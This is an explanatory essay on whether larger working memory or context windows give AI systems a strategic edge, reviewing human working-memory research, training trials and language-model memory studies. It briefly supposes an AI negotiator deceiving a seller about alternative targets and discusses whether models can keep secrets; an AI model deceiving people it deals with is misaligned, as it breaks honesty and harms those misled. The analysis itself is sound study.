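# Does a larger working memory give an AI system a strategic advantage?

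## Working memory, context windows and strategic advantage

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. People use it to carry a digit in mental arithmetic or to remember the start of a long sentence until they reach the end, and it fills up after a handful of items. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work from a stretch of text that can now be longer than *War and Peace*. A common argument is that machines will out-plan and out-deceive people because they can hold much more in mind.

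### Where the claim comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes working memory in a list of ten advantages that digital minds should have over biological ones. He puts human working memory at four or five chunks, each a group of items that a person treats as one. He writes that better hardware will allow machines larger working memories, which might let them grasp at once complex relationships that people can only work through slowly. He also warns that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

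The passage covers only grasping relationships, not lying or rivals, so an argument that more memory leads to power needs another premise. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI and extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning have let some human groups dominate others. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, but they had much the same brains as the people they conquered. The example therefore supports a link between better planning and power, but is no evidence that more memory improves planning.

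Put together, the claim needs all of the following to be true:

- A model's store does the job that working memory does in a person.
- Enlarging the store causes better reasoning, and does not merely accompany it.
- The gain continues at sizes far beyond anything a person has.
- Better reasoning brings better results against opponents, who can take notes, use computers and run AI systems of their own.

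### Working memory in people

Psychologists use the term for storage plus processing. Repeating a phone number takes storage. Saying it backwards takes processing as well.

George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates this with the string 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises each group. The number also varies with the material. People recall around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work by Chen and Cowan showing that when experimenters stop people from silently rehearsing, recall drops to about three chunks, whatever the length of the list or the size of the chunks.

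A chunk in human working memory has no fixed size. "007", for example, can be a single chunk that stands for a whole series of films a person keeps in long-term memory. Dividing a context window of a million tokens by a working memory of four chunks gives 250,000, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more information the AI system can use at once.

Researchers usually measure working memory capacity with a complex span task, in which people remember items while doing a second task. In the operation span version, the second task is arithmetic. A sample item from *Human performance across decision making, selective attention, and working memory tasks* has the letters L, Q and S to remember, with sums such as "(2 × 5) − 9 = 2" in between. The person judges each sum true or false (this one is false) and at the end picks out the letters in order. *Semantic and Syntactic Interference in Sentence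 Comprehension* describes an automated version in which each letter stays on screen for 800 milliseconds and each set contains three to seven letters. With three sets of each size, there are 3 × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) = 75 letters, and the score is the number recalled in the right position.

The sums are there to pull attention away from the letters. In *Working memory capacity as a unitary attentional construct*, Randall Engle's laboratory argued that span scores predict complex thinking because the test measures how well a person keeps information accessible despite interference and distraction. Others doubt that the sums add so much, and *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data* cites later studies in which simple span tasks, with no sums, measured the same thing. The dispute matters for AI because, if a high score mostly reflects control of attention, a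 larger store without better control would not give a system the advantage in complex thinking that high scorers have.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. Instructions, documents, earlier conversation, tool results and the reply all count toward it. Windows have grown many times over in a few years. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long.

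The model gets at this text through attention. At the current position it computes a score sᵢ for every earlier position i, and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights sum to one. The model takes the weighted average of what the earlier positions contain and uses the result in computing the next token. Each of the model's many layers has several of these mechanisms, called heads, and each head has its own weights. A head can draw on any earlier token, but giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. The number of pairs of tokens also grows roughly with the square of the length, so ten times the text means about a hundred times the pairs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the effect as an "attention budget" and compares it to limited human working memory.

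### What could count as working memory in a model

Four different things in a model have some right to the name.

| Store | What it holds | How long it lasts | Nearest thing in a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | All the text in the current call | Until someone cuts or summarises the text | Papers on a desk |
| Reasoning text | Steps the model writes before it answers | One turn or the whole conversation, depending on the model | Scratch paper |
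| Activations | Numbers that the layers compute at each token | As long as the text they come from | Holding something in mind |
| External memory | Notes, files or a searchable store outside the window | Across sessions, until deletion | A notebook |

Anthropic's documentation calls the context window a "working memory" for the model, but having text available to read is different from holding it in working memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls the standard window a passive, read-only buffer.

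Still, models fail in some of the ways people do. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 small open models the N-back task, which presents a series of letters and asks whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong scored the models using d′, which is 0 at chance and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches. The median score fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. As in people, errors clustered on lures, which are letters that match at a nearby but wrong distance. At N = 2, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

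All 24 letters stayed in the context window throughout. Gong examined the models' internals and found that on most missed matches, attention had landed on the right letter. Sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05, while halving the trace of the other letters' identities raised it by 0.60, so the errors came from competing letters interfering with the decision. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. A stronger model that wrote the positions down first would probably do better. But the result fits an observation in *Unable to Forget* (2025) that a longer context window does not directly improve how well a model handles interference.

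Digit-span scores show a limit to the comparison between context windows and human working memory. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 54 open models with people. On lists of nine digits to repeat forwards, the models got 75% right and people got 33%. On lists of three digits to repeat backwards, the models got 61% and people got 96%. Neither a larger nor a smaller capacity than the human one would explain both results. Hou and colleagues do not treat the models' scores as measures of capacity, because the digits stay visible to the model throughout.

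Reasoning text comes closer to the processing part of the human definition of working memory. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) suggested early on that a model's own output could store intermediate results, which would help explain why step-by-step solutions work. This text takes up room in the context window. Anthropic's older models drop it by default before the next turn, while the newer ones keep it.

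That difference determines whether a model can keep a secret. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For nine of the models, they added up to zero or very close to it, so these models denied nearly every number. One version of GPT-4o came near 1, but at a low-randomness setting about nine-tenths of its total came from the number 7, which looks more like a default answer than a choice.

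Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues explain why in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). Suppose a model sees only the public conversation, two secret words both fit everything said so far, and the next guess requires a different reply for each word. The model's input is the same in both cases, so its distribution of replies is too, and it must be wrong for at least one of the words. Its activations can't distinguish the two cases either, because the layers compute them from the same text. The proof assumes that the secret can vary. A model that always chose the same word after the same opening could stay consistent, but anyone with a copy of the model could predict the word.

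Baldelli and colleagues paused games of Hangman and copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked about different words that also fitted. Ordinary chat models failed to answer consistently whatever their size, and so did systems that retrieved old notes. A private written memory, updated at each turn, restored consistency. The model needed somewhere to write its word that the other player could not see, but this memory could be small because a secret word takes only a few tokens.

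External memory is the least like human working memory and may be the most useful of the four. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. A related technique, compaction, replaces a long working history with a short summary. Belcak and colleagues tested an extreme version on 500 software repairs, summarising after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% of them, compared with 84.4% when it kept its full history, while its longest context fell from 173,000 tokens to 15,000. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the context window would miss most of what such a system can remember.

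### Strategic advantage

Strategic advantage here means a better expected outcome against opponents who are pursuing their own goals. It is distinct from a higher score on a task done alone and from a successful lie. For example, a model negotiating the purchase of a company might find a hidden liability in 2,000 pages of contracts, which is solving a task alone. It might convince the seller that it is considering another target when it isn't, which is deception. Or it might pay less than the seller could have held out for, which is beating an opponent.

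Any of these can happen without the others. The model can find the liability and still overpay, and the seller can believe the lie but have no room to cut the price. Memory may also help with each in a different way. Reading the contracts requires a large memory, while lying requires a small private one and a record of what the seller has already heard. The other side's memory directly affects the result only in the contest.

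### The return exponent

The claim that more memory helps is too vague to use in a forecast. A simple way to make it precise is to model ability as a constant times memory to the power b, the return exponent. Ability grows in proportion to memory if b is 1 and does not grow at all if b is 0.

- Ten times the memory with b = 1 gives 10 times the ability.
- Ten times the memory with b = 0.1 gives 10^0.1, or about 1.26 times the ability.

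Two measurements are enough to estimate the exponent b: b = log(A₂/A₁) / log(M₂/M₁), where A is ability and M is memory. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems with 32,000 tokens and 44% with 128,000. Then b is about 0.07. If ability is instead measured by the fall in failures, from 60% to 56%, b is about 0.05, so an exponent means little unless we know how ability was measured. An exponent measured up to 128,000 tokens also may not hold at a million.

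The outcome of a contest depends on the ratio between the two sides. Suppose, for illustration, that each player's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' combined ability. With b = 0.1, a player with ten times its opponent's memory then wins about 56% of the time. If both players have the same amount of memory, each wins 50% of the time, however large that amount is.

### The order of judgement

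The claim is easiest to judge in this order:

1. Measure the memory. The advertised window is an upper limit on what a model can read in one call, and its usable part may be much smaller. External memory needs its own measurement.
2. Change the memory alone. A newer model usually has a longer window and better training, so comparing it with an older one mixes the two. Psychologists have the same problem with people, since those who score high on span tasks differ from the rest in other ways as well.
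3. Measure each outcome separately: tasks done alone, attempts to deceive, and contests.
4. Compare the result with what opponents have, including their notes, their software and any AI system they can rent with the same window.

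## What the link between working memory and reasoning in people shows

People who score high on working memory tests also tend to score high on reasoning tests. This strong link is the main human evidence for the idea that more memory makes a better thinker. But the studies behind it compared people with one another and didn't increase anyone's working memory.

### How strong the link is

Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal gave working-memory and reasoning tests to groups of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people for *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990). The participants were US Air Force recruits, according to Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*. One task showed them three letters, such as H, N and C, and the instruction "Add 4". The answer is L, R, G. Moving one letter four places is easy, but the person has to remember the result while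 working on the next letter. The correlations between working memory and reasoning were between 0.80 and 0.90, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

These are correlations between latent factors. A latent factor is a statistical estimate of what several tests have in common, so it leaves out whatever is specific to any one test.

Engle, Laughlin and colleagues (1999), in *Working Memory, Short-Term Memory, and General Fluid Intelligence*, investigated which part of working memory accounts for its link with reasoning. They gave 133 undergraduates 11 memory tasks and two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. One test was Raven's matrices, in which a person picks the missing piece of a pattern. The main analysis used three complex span tasks, which put sums, sentences or counting between the items to be remembered,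 and three tasks that only required repeating lists of words. A model that treated all six tasks as measures of one ability fitted the scores badly. A model with two abilities, working memory and short-term memory, fitted well, although the two correlated at 0.68.

Short-term memory predicted fluid intelligence only through its overlap with working memory. The correlations between people's estimated scores on the factors were 0.40 for working memory and fluid intelligence, 0.24 for short-term memory and fluid intelligence, and 0.54 for the two kinds of memory. Removing from working memory everything it shares with short-term memory leaves a correlation with fluid intelligence of

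(0.40 − 0.24 × 0.54) / √(1 − 0.54²) = 0.32

Doing the reverse leaves

(0.24 − 0.40 × 0.54) / √(1 − 0.54²) = 0.03

Engle and colleagues found that knowing how well people could repeat a list added almost nothing to what their scores on complex span tasks already predicted about their reasoning.

They concluded that the remaining part of working memory is control of attention. But they did not test attention directly, and in a footnote they call the conclusion "at best, an educated conjecture". Later work also weakened the case for separating short-term from working memory. In *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, Unsworth and Engle reanalysed earlier data and concluded that simple and complex span tasks largely measure the same processes. Complex span tasks are also not interchangeable with every other working memory test. Burgoyne (2024) found that operation span, a complex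 span task, and the N-back task, which Gong gave to language models, each predict a separate part of fluid intelligence.

The link also depends on how much time people have. In Adam Chuderski's study of 1,377 people aged 15 to 46, reported in Scientific American, working memory explained all of the variation in reasoning when people had 20 minutes for the test. When they had 60 minutes, it explained 38%, a correlation of about 0.62. With more time, people can learn from earlier problems or draw a diagram. An AI agent that works for hours and keeps notes is closer to the 60-minute group, so the weaker link is probably more relevant to it.

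### Why the estimates differ

Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.479 between working memory and general intelligence, even after correcting for unreliable tests. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 23%. In a critical reply the same year, Kane, Hambrick and Conway put the correlation between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence at 0.72, or 52% of the variation. Oberauer, Schulze, Wilhelm and Süß, also replying critically that year, reanalysed Ackerman and colleagues' data and arrived at 0.85, or 72%.

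Much of this gap comes from what each side removed from the scores. No test gives a person exactly the same score every time. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between people. The rest is noise, which pulls down the test's correlation with anything else. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

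Suppose a memory test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.40, and each has a reliability of 0.80. The correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.40 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.50.

But stable differences can also be specific to one test. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may do well on operation span every time, which raises the test's reliability without reflecting working memory. If only half of the variation in each test reflects the ability it shares with other tests of its kind, the correlation between the two latent factors is 0.40 / √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.80.

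The same raw scores have now given 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80, and each figure is right for a different purpose. An employer who wants to predict one test score from another should use 0.40. A psychologist who wants to know how closely the two abilities are related should use 0.80, if the tests cover the abilities well and don't overlap in content.

It is hard to measure working memory without also testing reasoning. One task from Kyllonen and Christal's battery tells people that the animals are before the furniture, the dog is before the cat and the lamp is before the couch. Each sentence disappears after five seconds, and the person then picks the correct order from eight choices. Engle and colleagues describe this as a verbal reasoning task, yet they used it to measure working memory. A memory test that contains a reasoning problem will correlate highly with reasoning for that reason alone.

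### What could explain the link

At least six explanations would produce a high correlation. They disagree about what would happen if a person's capacity grew and nothing else changed.

| Explanation | Why the two scores go together | If capacity alone grew |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Holding more partial results makes harder problems solvable | Reasoning improves until the problem fits |
| Attention control | The same control of attention helps on both tests | Little or no change |
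| Bindings | Both tests require linking items to places or roles | Reasoning improves only if the person can hold more links |
| Maintenance and disengagement | Attention control serves both keeping and dropping information | Gains where there is much to keep, perhaps none where there is much to drop |
| Processing speed | Faster people do better on both tests | Depends on whether speed works through memory |
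| Overlapping processes | The tests draw on many of the same processes | Reasoning improves until another process becomes the limit |

The argument about AI relies on the capacity account. A hard Raven's problem combines several rules about shapes, sizes and colours, and a person has to keep some of them in mind while testing others. Someone who can hold more rules in mind has a better chance of solving it, but if a problem needs only four at once, being able to hold a fifth doesn't help. If the account is right, capacity should also matter most on the most demanding problems, which experiments can check.

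Engle and colleagues illustrate the attention account with a car park. Someone who parks there for the first time can remember where the car is even after thinking about other things. A regular visitor has to pick out today's space from memories of all the earlier ones, and more room for memories wouldn't help with that. Evidence has gone against the rival idea that complex span scores just reflect skill at the sums. In an earlier experiment, Conway and Engle matched the difficulty of the sums to each person's arithmetic ability, and the memory scores still predicted reading comprehension just as well.

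Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008), in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence*, question the attention account. They favour the explanation that working memory is limited in the temporary bindings it can hold, which tie an item to its place or role. Knowing that the dog comes before the cat requires a binding, unlike knowing only that there is a dog and a cat. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion that a larger working memory might let a machine grasp complex relationships at once. But on this account, the important limit is how many relationships a system can combine, which a count of tokens doesn't measure.

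In 2016 Shipstead, Harrison and Engle distinguished two uses of attention, maintaining information and disengaging from it. In *Working Memory and Executive Attention*, Engle argues that memory tests mostly measure maintenance and reasoning tests mostly measure disengagement. He adds that some conclusions of his 2002 article now appear to be wrong. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) still attribute performance on both kinds of test to attention control. A person who has tried the wrong rule on a Raven's problem has to abandon it, and more storage capacity may not make that easier. The same could be true of a language model whose context window is full of its own failed attempts.

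The evidence on speed comes largely from children. Astrid Fry and Sandra Hale tested 214 people aged 7 to 19 for *Processing Speed, Working Memory, and Fluid Intelligence* (1996). Changes in speed accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement in working memory with age, and speed and working memory together accounted for almost half of the improvement in fluid intelligence. After adjusting for age, faster people still had more working memory, and people with more working memory still reasoned better. Fry and Hale interpret this as a chain in which speed improves memory and memory improves reasoning. If so, extra memory would help even a person who got no faster, but if speed acts on memory and reasoning separately, extra memory would not improve reasoning. The study did not change anyone's speed or memory, so the direction of each step is an assumption.

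The last explanation in the table, process overlap theory, does not require a general ability. In this theory, described in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), each test item draws on a sample of many separate mental processes, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. To show that this could work, Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 unrelated processes each. Fifty of these were attention processes that any test could use, and the rest were specific to verbal, spatial or fluid reasoning. An average verbal item used 6 attention processes and 14 verbal ones, while an average fluid reasoning item used 14 attention processes and 6 specific ones. A standard model with one general factor of intelligence fitted the resulting scores very well, although the simulation did not include a general factor.

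The simulation computes the chance of solving an item by multiplying two terms:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − b₁)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(s − b₂))

Here g is the person's level on the attention processes that the item uses, s is their level on the specific processes, and b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulty on each. If g equals b₁ and s equals b₂, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raising g by two standard deviations increases the chance to 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. But the chance cannot exceed 0.5 unless s rises too, however high g goes. If reasoning works like this, improving only one component brings smaller and smaller returns.

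The theory fits data from real people less well than simulated data. In the simulation, three measures of attention each predicted a separate part of the general factor. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier data sets, only one measure did. They attribute this mostly to the methods of the earlier studies. They may be right, but the theory still hasn't had the direct test it needs.

### Why no correlation can choose between them

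Let W be a person's working memory capacity and R their reasoning ability, both in standard deviations from the average. Here are two ways the world could be:

- Capacity causes reasoning: R = 0.64W + other influences.
- Attention, A, causes both: W = 0.8A + other influences, and R = 0.8A + other influences.

If the other influences are unrelated to one another and to the causes shown, working memory capacity (W) and reasoning (R) correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 whether capacity causes reasoning or attention causes both. But raising capacity by one standard deviation, with everything else unchanged, would raise reasoning by 0.64 standard deviations in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that capacity causes reasoning, because if attention caused both and each 0.8 were 1, extra capacity would still not improve reasoning. Causation could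 also run the other way, since a good reasoner may find cleverer ways to group the letters on a memory test.

Measuring attention and adjusting for it looks like a way out, but Conway and colleagues point out that attention tasks tend to have low reliability. Suppose attention explains the whole link and researchers measure it with a reliability of 0.5. Memory and reasoning then each correlate with the attention score at 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57. Adjusting for that score leaves a correlation between memory and reasoning of

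(0.64 − 0.57²) / (1 − 0.57²) ≈ 0.47

This would look like a direct effect of capacity, and there is none.

A correlation also can't supply the return exponent. It measures how tightly scores cluster around a line, but a forecast depends on how steep the line is and whether it continues beyond the data. The longest lists in Engle and colleagues' counting task had eight numbers, so a straight line through those scores is no basis for predicting how a system with a million tokens in its context window would perform.

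To find out whether capacity itself affects reasoning, researchers have to change it in an experiment, for instance by training people's working memory or by filling it with a second task.

### The same problem across generations of AI models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. GPT-6 Astra has a window about 500 times as long and is far better at reasoning. But OpenAI also changed much else, including the training data, the training methods and how much reasoning text a model writes before it answers.

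Fry and Hale (2000), in *Relationships among processing speed, working memory, and fluid intelligence in children*, conclude from a review of the literature that all three abilities develop together as children grow up. Any two of them would therefore correlate across a group of mixed ages, even if neither affected the other. Similarly, two abilities that both improve in newer AI models would correlate across models with different release dates.

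When context windows grow alongside improvements in training, comparing models can produce a convincing but false return exponent. Suppose each generation of a model has four times the window of the one before and scores 1.3 times as high, and that better training accounts for the whole gain. A plot of score against window size on logarithmic scales will show a perfectly straight line with a slope of log 1.3 / log 4, or about 0.19. That exponent implies that a window ten times as long would raise the score by about 55%, although in this example a longer window would have no effect.

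Comparing models released at the same time removes the effect of the date but leaves other differences, since a company that can afford to offer a long window may also be able to afford more training. Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of text in view. Belcak and colleagues did this by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its full working history. In the run without it, summaries preserved part of the history, so the small loss doesn't show that the history was useless. But training cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both runs.

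## What happens to reasoning when working memory is trained or loaded

People reason worse when a second task takes up part of their working memory. Training working memory for weeks makes them much better at the exercises they practise, but it has not reliably improved their reasoning.

### The first training result and its replication

Much of the enthusiasm for memory training goes back to *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008). Participants practised the dual N-back task, a harder version of the task that Gong gave to language models, for about 25 minutes a day. A square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter, and the person has to say whether the square's position, the letter or both match those from N steps earlier. N rises as the person improves, so the task stays difficult.

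Jaeggi and colleagues tested four groups before and after 8, 12, 17 or 19 days of working memory training, and gave four untrained groups the same tests. They reported that the trained groups gained more on tests of fluid intelligence, and that more training brought a larger gain. In their review, *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) report that training accounted for 7% of the variation in final scores. Training also improved digit span but not reading span, a complex span task with sentences in place of sums. Reasoning therefore seemed to improve without any gain on the kind of memory test that Engle and colleagues had found to predict it.

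Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) point out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that the result combines four separate experiments with only 7 to 11 people in a group. The groups that trained for 8 days took one reasoning test and the others took a second. On the second test, the 19-day groups had 20 minutes, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. Because the test or the time limit changed along with the amount of training, it is hard to say what extra training did. Only two of the four experiments showed a significant gain in reasoning.

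Redick and colleagues then ran their own trial. One group of young adults did 20 sessions of dual N-back, another did 20 sessions of an equally adaptive visual search task, and a third did no training. They chose visual search because earlier experiments with more than 500 people had found no relation between working memory capacity and skill at it. Everyone took 17 tests of mental ability before, halfway through and after the training period. Both training groups became much better at their own task, but neither improved on the ability tests. On six of the eight measures of fluid intelligence, the N-back group scored slightly lower at the end than at the start.

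Another trial, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, compared 20 sessions of dual N-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving targets. Improvements on the trained tasks lasted at least six months, but neither fluid intelligence nor performance on other working memory tests improved.

These trials are good evidence against a large benefit, but they could easily have missed a small one. For a simple comparison of two groups of n people, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is about

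2.8 × √(2 / n)

standard deviations. Redick and colleagues' N-back group had 24 people, which gives 0.81 standard deviations for two groups of that size. Using each person's earlier score makes the comparison more sensitive, but not sensitive enough to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 reliably. Without earlier scores, detecting 0.2 would take about 390 people in each group. *Reliable gains?* concludes that trials in this field are generally much too small, which is why so much of the argument has moved to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials.

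### Why the comparison group matters

People tend to do better the second time they take a reasoning test, even if they haven't trained in between. Researchers can subtract this practice effect by comparing trainees with an untrained group, called a passive control group. But people who have just spent a month on brain training may also expect to do better, and may try harder. An active control group does some other demanding training for the same number of hours, so it should have similar expectations.

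Suppose reasoning scores rise by three points in the group that trains working memory, two points in an active control group and one point in a passive control group. Compared with the passive group, the training group gains two extra points. Only one of those points comes from training working memory, and the other comes from effort and expectation. Using an active control group to separate these effects works only if both it and the training group expect to improve on the reasoning test, which researchers often don't check.

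The measured effect of working memory training on reasoning seems to depend on the control group. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* summarizes the largest meta-analysis, in which the effect on adults' nonverbal ability was 0.20 standard deviations against untreated groups and 0.10 against treated ones. For N-back training, the effects were 0.26 and 0.15.

Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, found no such gap. Their estimate was 0.19 with either kind of control group, and they see little reason to insist on active ones. However, that comparison used scores on working memory tests, so it doesn't show how much expectations affect scores on reasoning tests.

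### What the pooled trials found

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015) reports the most favourable pooled result, a small but significant gain in fluid intelligence across 20 studies of N-back training in healthy adults. Critics objected that many of the studies had passive control groups and that the calculation ignored baseline differences between groups. *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) reports that reanalysing the same data with only active control groups gives an effect of about zero.

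Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) conducted the larger meta-analysis, *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, which covers 87 publications and 145 comparisons. They found no convincing evidence of far transfer, meaning improvement on abilities unlike the one trained, when they compared trained people with active control groups.

Their data contain the small positive effects of 0.10 and 0.15 mentioned above, so "no convincing evidence" is a judgement about the quality of the evidence. The five largest effects behind the figure for adults all came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of nonverbal ability. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. If the trained group gains one point and the control group loses two, the standard calculation gives a training benefit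 of three points. There is no obvious reason for a month of control training to make anyone worse at reasoning, so most of the apparent benefit in those four studies is probably due to chance.

Sala and colleagues pooled 43 studies of 2,140 older people, who might have more room to improve. Rodas and colleagues pooled studies of healthy adults aged 18 to 64. They separated tests that closely resembled the training from tests that did not, because practice on one N-back task helps with another even if working memory has not improved.

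Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024) combined six meta-analyses in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*. These covered mindfulness, physical exercise and video games as well as memory exercises. The table gives all effects in standard deviations.

| Meta-analysis | Trained or very similar tasks | Other memory tests | Reasoning and other far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, mixed ages | about 0.8 | about 0.3 | below 0.1 on average |
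| Sala and colleagues, older adults | 0.877 | 0.274 | 0.121 overall, −0.008 against active control groups |
| Rodas and colleagues, adults aged 18 to 64 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.007 (fluid intelligence only) |
| Syed and colleagues, healthy adults | no separate figure | 0.335 | not measured |

The benefit shrinks quickly as the test becomes less like the training. A gain of 1.14 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 87th percentile, while a gain of 0.18 would move them to the 57th. Judging the training only by scores on the trained task would therefore greatly overestimate how much it improves performance on other tasks.

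Syed and colleagues' figure for working memory is the largest, but they pooled no reasoning tests, so it is not evidence about reasoning. They expected practising memory tasks to raise working memory more than the other programmes did, but found no significant difference. If mindfulness and exercise work about as well, part of the gain may come from better concentration or more effort on the final test.

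Trials in children have had mixed results. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*, gave 10 training sessions to 42 children and compared them with 27 others. Working memory improved, but intelligence did not. *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training* reports that intelligence did improve. However, it attributes the gain to children getting better at holding back a wrong response, so the result does not support the idea that they reasoned better because they could hold more in mind.

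### Whether training raised capacity at all

The failed trials may not show whether greater capacity improves reasoning, because the training may never have raised capacity. People who practise N-back can raise their scores without gaining capacity, by learning to group the letters, rehearse them in a rhythm or respond to a feeling of familiarity. Guye and von Bastian (2017) gave 142 people aged 65 to 80 either 25 sessions of memory training or an active control task, and found no improvement even on untrained memory tests, so their trial can't show what extra capacity would do.

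The reply holds up when we put numbers on it. Take the earlier example in which one standard deviation of extra capacity raises reasoning by 0.64 standard deviations. If training really raised capacity by 0.18, reasoning should improve by

0.18 × 0.64 ≈ 0.12

standard deviations. For fluid intelligence, *Can we enhance working memory?* gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.118. A strong causal effect would therefore sit at the very edge of what the data allow. Pooling 33 comparisons and 2,729 people was barely enough to tell it apart from no effect.

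Rodas and colleagues also checked whether trials with larger gains in working memory had larger gains in reasoning. Each extra standard deviation of gain in working memory went with an extra 0.135 standard deviations of gain in reasoning, which was not significant (standard error 0.228, 95% interval about −0.31 to 0.58). They conclude that the two gains are unrelated, but the data are also consistent with a fairly strong relation. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no relation across their own, larger set of trials, which makes it somewhat more likely that the gains are unrelated.

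A two-year trial in Germany is harder to dismiss. Researchers followed 225 pupils who were about 14 at the start (Young, 2022, *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*). Around half trained on three memory tasks for an hour every two weeks, 40 hours in all. They did far better than the control group on those tasks, but the training did not improve their intelligence.

The trial tests the capacity account only if the pupils gained more than skill at the three tasks. Young reports that the researchers' analysis pointed to a more general improvement in working memory. If so, the pupils had more working memory but reasoned no better, which counts directly against the capacity account. However, Syed and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial as improving only the trained tasks, in which case it is one more trial that did not increase capacity.

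Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, trained people on complex span tasks instead of N-back. The gains carried over to similar tasks with different materials, but not to fluid intelligence. Gains on similar tasks are better evidence of increased capacity than a gain on the trained task alone, but people may have learned a trick for remembering letters between sums that also works for words between sentences. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* explains that when transfer fails, it is hard to know whether the training did not work, the two abilities are only weakly related, or the researchers chose the wrong tests.

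### Occupying working memory with a second task

Reducing working memory is much easier than increasing it. Experimenters usually rely on the model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. It has a central executive, which controls attention, and two stores. The phonological loop holds speech sounds and the visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions. If people reason worse while a second task occupies one of these parts, they probably use that part to reason.

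Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 students at Heidelberg 18 problems from a difficult version of Raven's matrices. A metronome ticked once a second throughout. Each student had one of four instructions, assigned at random:

| Second task | Part it should occupy | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the metronome | None | Baseline |
| Count aloud from 1 to 4, over and over | Phonological loop | None detected |
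| Press four keys in clockwise order | Visuospatial sketchpad | None detected |
| Say digits from 0 to 9 in random order | Central executive | Clearly lower scores |

Producing random digits is hard because a person has to avoid counting upwards, remember which digits have come up recently and choose ones that have not. The students who produced random digits solved fewer problems than the rest but did not take significantly longer. The difference between the groups accounted for 15% of the variation in scores.

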